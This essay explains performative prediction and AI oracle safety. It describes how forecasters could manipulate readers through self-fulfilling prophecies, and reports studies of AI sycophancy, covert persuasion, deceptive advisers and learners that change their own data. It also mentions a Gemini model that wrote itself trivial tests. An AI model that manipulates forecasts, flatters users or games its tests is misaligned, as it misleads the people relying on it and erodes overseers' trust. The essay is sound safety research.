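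One solution is to reward the oracle for how well the patient does instead of how accurate its prediction was. The oracle would then get a higher reward if the doctor chose A. But the designers would have to define a good outcome, as they would for some versions of the planning oracle.

Hudson's solution is to use two or more oracles and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. Suppose two oracles forecast both treatments, and the doctor uses the more favourable forecast for each. If the first oracle gives A a probability of 0.2 and the second honestly gives 0.5, the doctor still chooses A. The first oracle's expected error is (0.2 − 0.5)² + 0.25 = 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the first scores −0.09 and the second scores 0.09. If both lie, the doctor chooses B and each scores zero, but either could gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A. Neither oracle gains by steering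 the doctor toward a treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, because it would be easier for both.

Hudson proved that, in this setting, only competition of this kind can give the right incentives unless the designers say which outcomes they prefer. He infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. He also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became accurate about the actions the simulated decision-maker took, but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Training with competitive scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

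The main proof assumes that all the oracles know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiment allowed some disagreement, but only between versions of the same model in a very simple world. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what he would order at each. An oracle could still influence his choice of dish by predicting that he will not enjoy his meal, which might lead him to order something cheap.

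### Forecasts that settle down without a plan

Designers can also remove the fourth premise by changing how the oracle searches. In an approach that Oesterheld and colleagues take from the performative-prediction literature, developers publish a forecast, see how people react, and adjust the forecast to match what happened. Each adjustment treats the reaction as fixed, so the new forecast is not rewarded for changing it. In the first petrol example, a forecast of 90 per cent leads to a true chance of 74 per cent. Announcing 74 leads to 64.4, and announcing that leads to about 58.6. The forecasts approach 50 per cent, which is the honest answer that had the worst score.

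This produces accurate forecasts without making the oracle prefer one outcome to another, but the result can depend heavily on the starting point. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, the process leads to a 10 per cent chance of a run if the starting forecast is below 60 per cent, and to a 90 per cent chance if it is above. A high starting forecast can therefore lead to a run in which depositors lose their money, even though no one chose that outcome.

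*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) divides most of the proposed algorithms into those that look for a stable forecast, as here, and those that look for the lowest error after people have reacted. The second goal, called "performative optimality", is what makes the oracle dangerous in the bank example. The review recommends against relying on automatic retraining where mistakes could do serious harm, as in bail or credit decisions.

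### Which premise each objection denies

An objection to the first premise is that people could leave the forecasts unread. That would make the oracle useless, so designers who use this approach hide only some of the answers.

Merton's comet suggests an objection to the second. Many useful questions are about things that readers cannot affect, such as an eclipse or the result of an experiment that has already finished. Ordinary scoring rules work as intended for these questions, and a cautious designer could allow only these. Boeken and colleagues also mention forecasting so short a time ahead that policy has no time to change the result, as some epidemiologists did during the pandemic. But a forecast for next week would not help a hospital that needs months to hire nurses.

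Someone could also accept that forecasts influence events but doubt that the effect is large or predictable. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, can influence the results. A high price on a candidate might attract donors, or it might make supporters complacent and mobilise the other side. The paper treats the size of the effect as an open question. Researchers also have to measure how strongly people react to AI forecasts.

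Under the third premise, the oracle must predict its own readers, but it does not need to know *f* exactly. In the petrol example, where the honest answer is 50 per cent, an extreme forecast scores best whenever the slope of the reaction function is above one half. An oracle that estimated the slope as anywhere between 0.55 and 0.9 would therefore choose an extreme forecast. If the slope were below one half, the honest forecast would score best, so an oracle that badly misjudged its influence might gain nothing by exaggerating.

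John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, questioned the third premise in another way. He described a predictor that models most of the world roughly and models a part in detail, including itself, only when this would improve its predictions. Such a system might never model how its own forecasts affect people. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, gave a reason to doubt that this would be enough to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. If the predictor's model of the world includes very accurate predictors whose forecasts people act on, it might still produce such prophecies without a detailed model of itself.

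The fourth premise is true by definition for an agent that compares possible forecasts and announces the one with the best expected score. It may be false for a model fitted to past data, because its forecasts could not have affected events that had already happened. Hudson replies that such a model might still learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, and might use that search once people start reading its answers.

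## How people respond to answers from AI systems today

The argument against forecasting oracles assumes that predictions change what people do. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested a related idea with a game based on Newcomb's paradox, a decision theory puzzle in which someone predicts your choice before you make it.

A player sees two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A always holds one dollar. The player learns that an AI system has already predicted the choice. Box B holds three dollars if the system predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player doesn't know the prediction and can't change what is in the box.

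| The player's choice | If Box B holds $3 | If Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, whichever choice the AI predicted. But a player who thinks the AI can foresee the choice may expect three dollars from Box B alone and only one from both.

In the first experiment, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what went in the box. In the second, with 601 people, the shares were 42 to 45 per cent with an AI and about 15 per cent with a random device. No AI system predicted anything, so the difference came from what people believed about AI. A third experiment gave 303 people imaginary decisions, such as whether to attend a job interview after another employer had predicted whether they would. Participants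 gave up the sure benefit in 27 per cent of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when nobody had. People therefore reacted to being predicted, and an AI had no more influence than a human expert.

### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In the last experiment, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted Box B alone for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. The predictions never changed, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because people changed their choices. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

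Much of the rise has a simpler explanation. When the AI always predicted that players would take both boxes, Box B was always empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing. Players therefore had a financial reason to switch to both boxes, and switching made the prediction correct. The experiment had no group that played five rounds with the same payments and no AI, so it cannot show how much of the change came from faith in the prediction. Money is a weaker explanation for the 31 per cent of this group who still took only Box B in the fifth round, after it had been empty every time. It also doesn't easily explain why the share who took only Box B hardly changed in the other group, where players could have earned an extra dollar by taking both boxes.

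Players also chose before they saw each prediction, whereas depositors read a forecast of a bank run before deciding what to do. Still, the experiment shows how observers could credit an AI with foresight when people had actually adapted to the AI.

Randomised trials give strong evidence that people react to an AI's answers. There is much less evidence that an AI can predict how a particular answer will change what people do. A few systems choose their words based on how they predict people will react, but their developers trained them to persuade people or win their approval, not to make accurate forecasts.

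### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, about two fifths of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later.

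Information made the most difference to how persuasive a given model was. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, while giving it details about the individual user added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. But the instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. The March version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other instructions and 62 per cent of the time under this one. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. These results weaken the hope that an oracle will be safe if it sticks to facts, because the models were most persuasive when they gave a long list of relevant facts.

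Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to messages of about 51 words, written at human speed, did. The AI then matched the coached debaters, but it still had a large effect, moving opinions by nearly 10 points.

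Not every comparison favours AI. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* (2025), describes an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds.

### From opinions to actions

A bank run depends on what depositors do, and people can change their opinions without changing their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to talk with a model that tried to get them to sign a real petition. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. This is a large effect, but signing took little effort and the participants were paid to have the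 conversation.

Studies of whether AI can change how much real money people donate have had mixed results. In the trials against human experts, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on donations when the AI was not instructed to persuade. Some of the 572 participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who had talked to ChatGPT gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to another person and £30.40 for those who had talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. People rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers, but this did not change how much they gave.

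The AI may have had little effect because it adapted to the people it was advising. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did.

Ordinary use also seems to weaken persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten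 times as much.

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Among those who did, people who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded than people who had fewer. The chatbot's remarks were made in passing, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words on the subject in the open conversation. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot's instructions restrained. A company willing to be more forceful might have more effect, but users already rated the covert version as slightly more biased.

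Someone who asks an oracle whether a bank will fail has already raised the subject, wants a full answer about that bank, and will probably read it carefully. In that respect, the open conversation is the better guide to how people would respond to an oracle. However, its participants had just spent several minutes with a system arguing for one side, and an oracle's forecast may be a single number.

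### Answers that people like to hear

Sycophancy can influence people even when nobody has asked a model to persuade them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

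The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions after one conversation and did not check whether people later apologised.

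Reddit may be a harsh standard, since its users like to argue. Maier and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing ChatGPT with human advisers who had the same task. ChatGPT still affirmed people's plans more often, in 87 per cent of conversations compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Yet donations did not change, so agreement can make people surer of themselves without affecting what they do.

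People may also seek out flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Given a choice, most people picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses logs of long conversations between chatbots and people who had come to hold delusions, such as the belief that they had made a chatbot conscious. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6 per cent of their messages and the users in 15.3 per cent of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, and because the logs were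 chosen for conversations that went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often such delusions occur.

### Using advice from a possible liar

People who use an oracle might protect themselves by learning when to distrust it. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed a way to study this. A chess player receives advice from a program that plays far better. The program may be friendly, designed to help the player win, or designed to make the player lose, and the player knows only the probability of each. Researchers would measure how likely the program must be to be friendly before the player does better with its advice than without it. If players did best to ignore any program with less than a 40 per cent chance of being friendly, the oracle approach would look less promising than if the threshold were 20 per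 cent.

A player should sometimes follow an adviser that is probably lying. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and the adviser has a 15 per cent chance of being honest. A player who follows its advice wins at least 15 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a player who guesses. Miller and colleagues want to avoid such cases because they can't learn anything from them about a person's ability to judge the advice.

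A hostile chess adviser has to suggest moves that look good to a human but turn out badly later, because the player will stop listening if the moves are obviously bad. This requires knowledge of human psychology as well as chess. A friendly adviser can also lose the player's trust, because the best move can look absurd and a hostile adviser could offer the same reassurances.

The proposal contains no results. In *Deception Chess*, an organiser tried a small version with human advisers, two of whom were secretly trying to make the player lose. The player beat the computer opponent and felt the advice improved his moves. Yet he thought there was a 70 per cent chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had given good advice for most of the game to earn his trust, then ran out of time to betray him. The advisers were only somewhat better than the player, and the organiser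 ran no more than two games.

Researchers have since run a larger test with AI advisers, using questions about science, logic and probability instead of chess. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students each discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student, and students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

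| GPT-4.5's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students learned something from the record, but most still gave in to an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. They felt unsure about the fifth question, which partly explains the high figures. Across the four experiments, people who saw the correct answers followed a reliable assistant 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively. Jones and colleagues also found that students could tell that an assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was mistaken or deceiving them.

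The puzzles were low-stakes, and the questions were hard enough that students scored near chance at first. Still, the need for feedback is a serious problem for oracles, because people often could not check an oracle's answers before acting on them.

Distrust does not always protect people either. In a small study of computer security, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), some participants followed a chatbot's bad advice even though they rated their trust in it as very low. One opened firewall ports and then said an average person should not rely on a chatbot for this. However, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

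### Forecasts and scores that changed what they measured

Some of the clearest cases outside experiments involve scores. Investors use software to score the tone of company reports. In 2011, researchers published a list of words that count as negative in finance, which developers then used to train this software. According to a study that the US National Bureau of Economic Research summarised in December 2020, companies that expected many machine readers responded by using fewer words from the list. They did not cut back as much on similar words that only an older, general dictionary counted as negative, which suggests they were writing for the software. The effect was small, about a tenth of a percentage point for each standard deviation of machine readership.

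A forecast can also limit what is possible. Suppose a shop predicts that it will sell 100 loaves and orders 100, but 200 customers each want one. It sells exactly 100, so the forecast looks perfectly accurate even though half the customers leave without bread. Governments have made people more predictable on purpose, for instance by introducing fixed surnames so that officials could identify them for taxes and conscription.

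Famous public forecasts provide weaker evidence. Confident predictions that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 US election may have kept some of her supporters at home, and an alarming forecast about Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014–15 may have helped prompt the response that kept it from coming true. In both cases, people had many other reasons to act as they did. Stock option prices are said to have moved toward those given by the Black–Scholes formula once traders adopted it. But traders could also use the formula to profit from prices that differed from it, so some of that movement would have happened even if most traders had ignored it.

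### Predicting the reaction and using it

To estimate a reaction function, researchers could tell drivers in some towns that there is a 20 per cent chance of a petrol shortage and drivers in other towns that there is an 80 per cent chance, then compare how many filled their tanks. The trials above show that text changes what people think and sometimes what they do, but none of them varied a forecast in this way, so they don't show how behaviour changes with the number an oracle announces.

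The 2025 persuasion trials come closest to testing whether a system can predict a reaction and exploit it. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the trained model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones. It raised one small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial model. It also reduced the share of accurate claims from the open models by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had instructed them to make false claims.

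This is direct evidence that a system can use predicted reactions to choose more influential text. The gains were modest, and the skill may not carry over to behaviour. In the petition experiments, the methods that changed opinions most were no better at getting signatures. The correlation between the effects on opinions and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second experiment. These figures are imprecise because there were so few cases, but they are a reason to doubt that a system trained to predict opinions could also predict whether depositors will withdraw their money.

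Developers of commercial chatbots predict users' reactions too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models that estimate whether a user will give an answer a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The team found these estimates unsuitable as a direct training target because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a chatbot could score well by flattering users. The team kept the estimates as one of several scores for ranking possible answers.

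Training on human ratings can have the same effect without a separate model of the user's next click. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that such training makes a model more sycophantic when flattering answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. This can happen even if raters don't want flattery in general, as long as they prefer it often enough in the particular answers they compare for training to reinforce agreement.

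## A predictor that was never told to influence anything

The persuasive chatbots in those trials had instructions to change people's minds, and training on human ratings rewards whatever pleases the raters. A plain predictor has no such instructions or ratings, and its developers only adjust it until its forecasts match what happened. Whether this creates an incentive to steer its readers depends on when the outcomes happened and how the training program calculates each adjustment.

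### Three ways to train the same forecaster

In the earlier example, when the petrol forecaster announces a probability *p* of a shortage, the true chance of one becomes 0.49 + 0.3*p*. The only self-consistent forecast is 70 per cent, but 85 per cent gets the best score.

Developers can train the forecaster on a fixed set of past data. Suppose that, before anyone published forecasts, 60 per cent of similar towns ran out of petrol. For each recorded case, the training program compares the model's forecast with the outcome and adjusts the model to reduce the gap. Those outcomes happened before the model existed, so training can't reward it for influencing drivers. It learns to answer 60 per cent. When people start reading its forecasts, the true chance rises to 67 per cent, so its forecast is now too low.

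Developers can instead train it on outcomes that follow its own published forecasts. The model announces a number, drivers react, and the program adjusts the model once it is clear whether the town ran out. The forecast can now affect the outcome, but gradient descent, the usual training method, ignores this effect. It calculates how the penalty would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different but the outcome had stayed the same.

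In repeated retraining, developers deploy a model, collect data that it has affected, then train a new model on that data and deploy it. Each round of training treats the data as fixed, even though the previous model helped produce it.

A program that learned by trial and error would instead publish varied forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more common, as many reinforcement learning methods do. Forecasts that made the outcome more certain would score better, so the program would learn to make them. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this kind of learning leads toward the best-scoring forecast, while gradient descent on live outcomes leads toward a self-consistent one. The table shows the average push on the petrol forecast under each method, with positive numbers raising the forecast.

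| Announced forecast | True chance | Push with the outcome held fixed | Push that includes the effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| 70% | 70% | **0** | +0.12 |
| 80% | 73% | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| 85% | 74.5% | −0.21 | **0** |
| 90% | 76% | −0.28 | −0.04 |

For squared error, the push with the outcome held fixed is 2(*f*(*p*) − *p*), which is zero only when the forecast is correct. The forecast's effect on drivers adds *f* ′(*p*)(2*p* − 1), which rewards making the event more predictable.

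### What a stop-gradient blocks

A stop-gradient is an instruction to use a value in a calculation but treat it as a constant when calculating slopes. Oesterheld and colleagues write the resulting objective as *S*(*p*, ⊥*f*(*p*)), where ⊥ marks the value that the program treats as constant. Developers who train on live outcomes with gradient descent get this effect without adding a stop-gradient, because the drivers are not part of the program, so the program cannot calculate a slope through them.

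The stop-gradient removes the pressure to exaggerate, along with any pressure to favour one self-consistent forecast over another because it scores better. But people still react to the forecasts, and training can still end at a harmful self-consistent one, such as the 90 per cent chance of a bank run.

Developers can also undo the effect of a stop-gradient, even if every training run uses one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if developers try many training settings and keep whichever gets the best total score on live outcomes, their search favours settings whose forecasters exploit their influence.

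### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Performative Prediction* when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, one that retraining would leave unchanged. In their condition, the sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by a given amount. The penalty must curve upward at a rate of at least γ, and its slope must change no faster than β as the parameters or the data change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

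For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are equal, so the reaction function must have a slope below 1 to meet the condition. The petrol example has a slope of 0.3, so each round removes 70 per cent of the remaining distance to the self-consistent forecast.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same form as the pandemic case, no public forecast is correct, and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. In another, the penalty is a straight line instead of a curve, and the model keeps jumping between extremes however weak its influence is.

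Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using 18,357 records from a real data set. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but did not settle when they could change them a lot. A version that took one small gradient step per round also settled when applicants could change little, although none of the levels of change tested met the condition under which it was proven to settle. The proven conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least in this simulation.

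Newer work relaxes some of these requirements. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows convergence for a broader class of problems by also using data from earlier rounds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if part of the outcome does not depend on the model and developers penalize large predictions.

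Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes because of its quality alone, and each predicted minute adds three more because the platform displays the video more prominently. Starting from zero, ordinary retraining produces predictions of 10 minutes, then 40, then 130. With a penalty of the strength Hardt suggests, each new prediction is (10 + 3 × the old one)/7, and the predictions settle at 2.5 minutes, but people then watch for 17.5. If all videos responded this way, the predictions could still rank them by quality, but would be badly wrong as forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for oracles because they make the scoring rule improper. The same penalty would make a forecaster who believed in a 70 per cent chance of rain announce 10 per cent.

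Hardt shows how to use two successive updates to estimate the strength of the feedback and correct for it, but this works only if the feedback stays the same between them. Data that a model has affected is also easy to misread. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app whose existing users fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes research in which people relied too heavily on a model's predictions, and training the model on the resulting data increased its false alarms.

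### A predictor with no model of itself

A predictor can exploit its influence deliberately only if it represents that influence in some way. John_Maxwell argued that an ordinary predictor would be a "dualist", after the philosophical view that mind and world are separate. The predictor's model of the world might include a machine that makes forecasts, but it would treat that machine like any other object and not connect it with the forecast it was computing.

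One of his reasons was that a predictor could not simulate itself in full detail, because the simulated predictor would need its own simulation, and so on without end. At some point it would have to stop or use a rougher description. It also couldn't use its answer as an input before producing it. He compared this with a stock analyst who realises that publishing a prediction will make it false and so looks for one that will stay true, an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

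Abram Demski, whose Predict-O-Matic story had prompted the post, replied that a predictor could have a good idea of its next answer without knowing it exactly, because its past answers might follow a pattern. He also thought that a predictor could arrive at self-consistent forecasts without searching for them. The man who asks every morning what he will do could settle into a routine as the machine learns his new habits and reinforces them. A predictor that foresaw this process might predict the final routine from the start.

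Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued that training would favour a predictor that recognised itself. If the data forced a predictor to model its own behaviour, one that did not recognise itself would store the same information twice, once to make predictions and once to describe the machine making them. A simpler model would use one copy for both. John_Maxwell replied that training data are usually not about the model, and compared the argument to expecting a file-compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. The two did not reach agreement.

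Lukas Finnveden pointed out that John_Maxwell was imagining training on a fixed set of records, while he himself was imagining a predictor that makes forecasts about the real world and is rewarded when they come true. He agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, would probably not search for self-consistent forecasts. But learning from live outcomes by trial and error would favour a model that accounted for its own influence. He added that developers might start training on live outcomes while thinking they were still doing ordinary supervised learning. This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because the argument for dualism is strongest for fixed data and weakest for trial and error.

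John_Maxwell offered a $100 prize for a clear account of how a dualist predictor could go wrong. The winner, a commenter called Bunthut, imagined a predictor with one rough belief about a metal box on a desk, which is actually the predictor itself. It believes that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. A user asks how likely her digital records are to survive for a century. If the box gives a low number, she will put less effort into protecting them and keep more on paper, which requires paperclips. The predictor therefore expects the box to give the lowest number that would prove correct. Since that number would be correct, the predictor gives it as its answer, which makes its belief about the box true. The predictor doesn't need a detailed model of itself for this to happen, but the story doesn't explain how it would acquire such a strange belief.

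His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, adds another route that requires only repeated use. Suppose people keep asking the petrol forecaster the same question, and its data always include its last published answer. If it correctly predicts how drivers will react to that answer, its successive answers might be 60 per cent, 67, 69.1 and 69.7, approaching the self-consistent forecast without further training. Two predictors that receive each other's answers could do the same, even if neither has any information about itself.

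He also described a predictor that simulates a less powerful copy of itself, which simulates another, and so on until the innermost copy crashes. Each outer copy predicts how people would react to the answer from the copy inside it, so each layer brings the forecast one step closer to being self-consistent. As a partial remedy, he suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the predictor and every similar machine, then asking separately about particular actions.

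### A one per cent leak

Vanessa Kosoy gave a numerical argument in the comments on John_Maxwell's original post. A predictor repeatedly announces A or B. When it announces A, A happens 99 per cent of the time and B the other 1 per cent. When it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that its announcements have no effect, estimates how often B happens, and announces B with that probability each time.

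If the predictor announces B with frequency *f*, B happens with frequency *f* + 0.01(1 − *f*), which is higher than *f* unless *f* is 1. Because B happens slightly more often than predicted, the predictor learns to announce it more often, which makes B more common still. Kosoy shows that the predictor ends up announcing B essentially every time, even though its training never rewarded it for influencing the outcome, and this would happen even if B were a disaster.

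The speed depends on how the predictor uses old data. If developers retrain it on a large new batch each time and discard the earlier ones, the frequency of B predictions starts at zero and reaches 1 − 0.99ⁿ after *n* batches. It passes one half after 69 batches and 99 per cent after 459. Kosoy's predictor instead uses every past round, so the expected gap between its estimate and certainty shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power of −0.01. Halving the gap would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many rounds, or roughly a million trillion trillion. The proof's conclusion about where the process ends is correct, but with these numbers the process is a practical concern only if developers give recent data much more weight than old data.

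### Hidden incentives to change the data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020) tested whether a learner would change its own future data to make its task easier. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not learn to follow it more often than chance, however much it trained. Their tests were simple enough that any learner affected by the incentive should have been able to exploit it.

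In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier. In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The researchers gave future rewards no weight, so the learner was supposed to defect.

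Ordinary learners behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often accepted a lower current score to make later rounds easier. Each learner still trained only on its immediate result, but selection favoured those that had benefited from their earlier choices.

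A further experiment shows that selection between learners is not the only cause. In three of five runs with no outer selection, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, failed by cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, its cooperative moves mostly followed earlier cooperation, and it credited the current move with rewards that were high because of the previous one.

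Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice helped another. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in most versions of the two tests. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent.

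These are small experiments from 2020, and the researchers designed the simulated users so that recommendations would change them. Still, a company could create a similar selection process by publishing forecasts from twenty models and keeping those with the best records. The Gemini model that learned to write itself trivial tests is a related case in a much larger system, but ordinary reinforcement learning directly rewarded that strategy, so this case does not show that training only for prediction would produce the same behaviour.

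### Several aims that fit the same data

Training on a fixed data set avoids rewarding influence, but the data include no examples of how the model should behave once its answers affect the outcome. Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that several different internal aims could therefore earn the same training score. In one of their examples, an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the model announces 80 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance if it announces 30 per cent. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21 respectively.

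| Internal aim | What the model might do once people read its answers |
|---|---|
| Report the probabilities it estimates | Give either forecast, with no preference based on score |
| Get the best expected score on this question | Announce 80 per cent |
| Give as many accurate answers as possible | Steer people toward asking many easy questions |
| Make as few errors as possible in total | Discourage people from asking questions |
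| Make past forecasts turn out right | Use later answers to influence events it has already forecast |

The model could give the same answer to each training question under all five aims. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the aims, because they lead to different answers only when the model's answers affect events or future questions.

Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting has an advantage because it is simpler. A model has to estimate the probabilities either way, and working out which announcement would score best takes extra computation that doesn't improve its score on past data. They also consider it plausible that training would produce a model that optimizes only for the current question. When a commenter asked why they did not just assume this, one of them replied that nothing in training favors such a model and that nobody could guarantee or test for it.

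Even caring only about the current question might not be enough. A model could treat its decision as evidence about what similar models, or the same model on other occasions, will decide. It might then accept a worse score on one question because it expects the others to do the same, so that all of them gain. A fixed data set would not reveal this, because no forecast in it affects another.

They also suggest that the self-consistent forecasts a model reaches might often look good to their readers. If a forecast says that someone will do something and regret it, that person can do something else. But this protection fails when each person acts sensibly and the group still suffers, as when investors sell because they expect others to sell.

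### Goals that developers did not intend

An inner optimiser is a goal-directed process that training produces inside a model without anyone intending it. A predictor would contain an inner optimiser if it learned to compare possible announcements and choose the one with the best expected score. A stop-gradient does not rule this out, because it controls how training adjusts the model, not what the finished model computes. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue a different objective on new predictions even if training gave it the right incentives.

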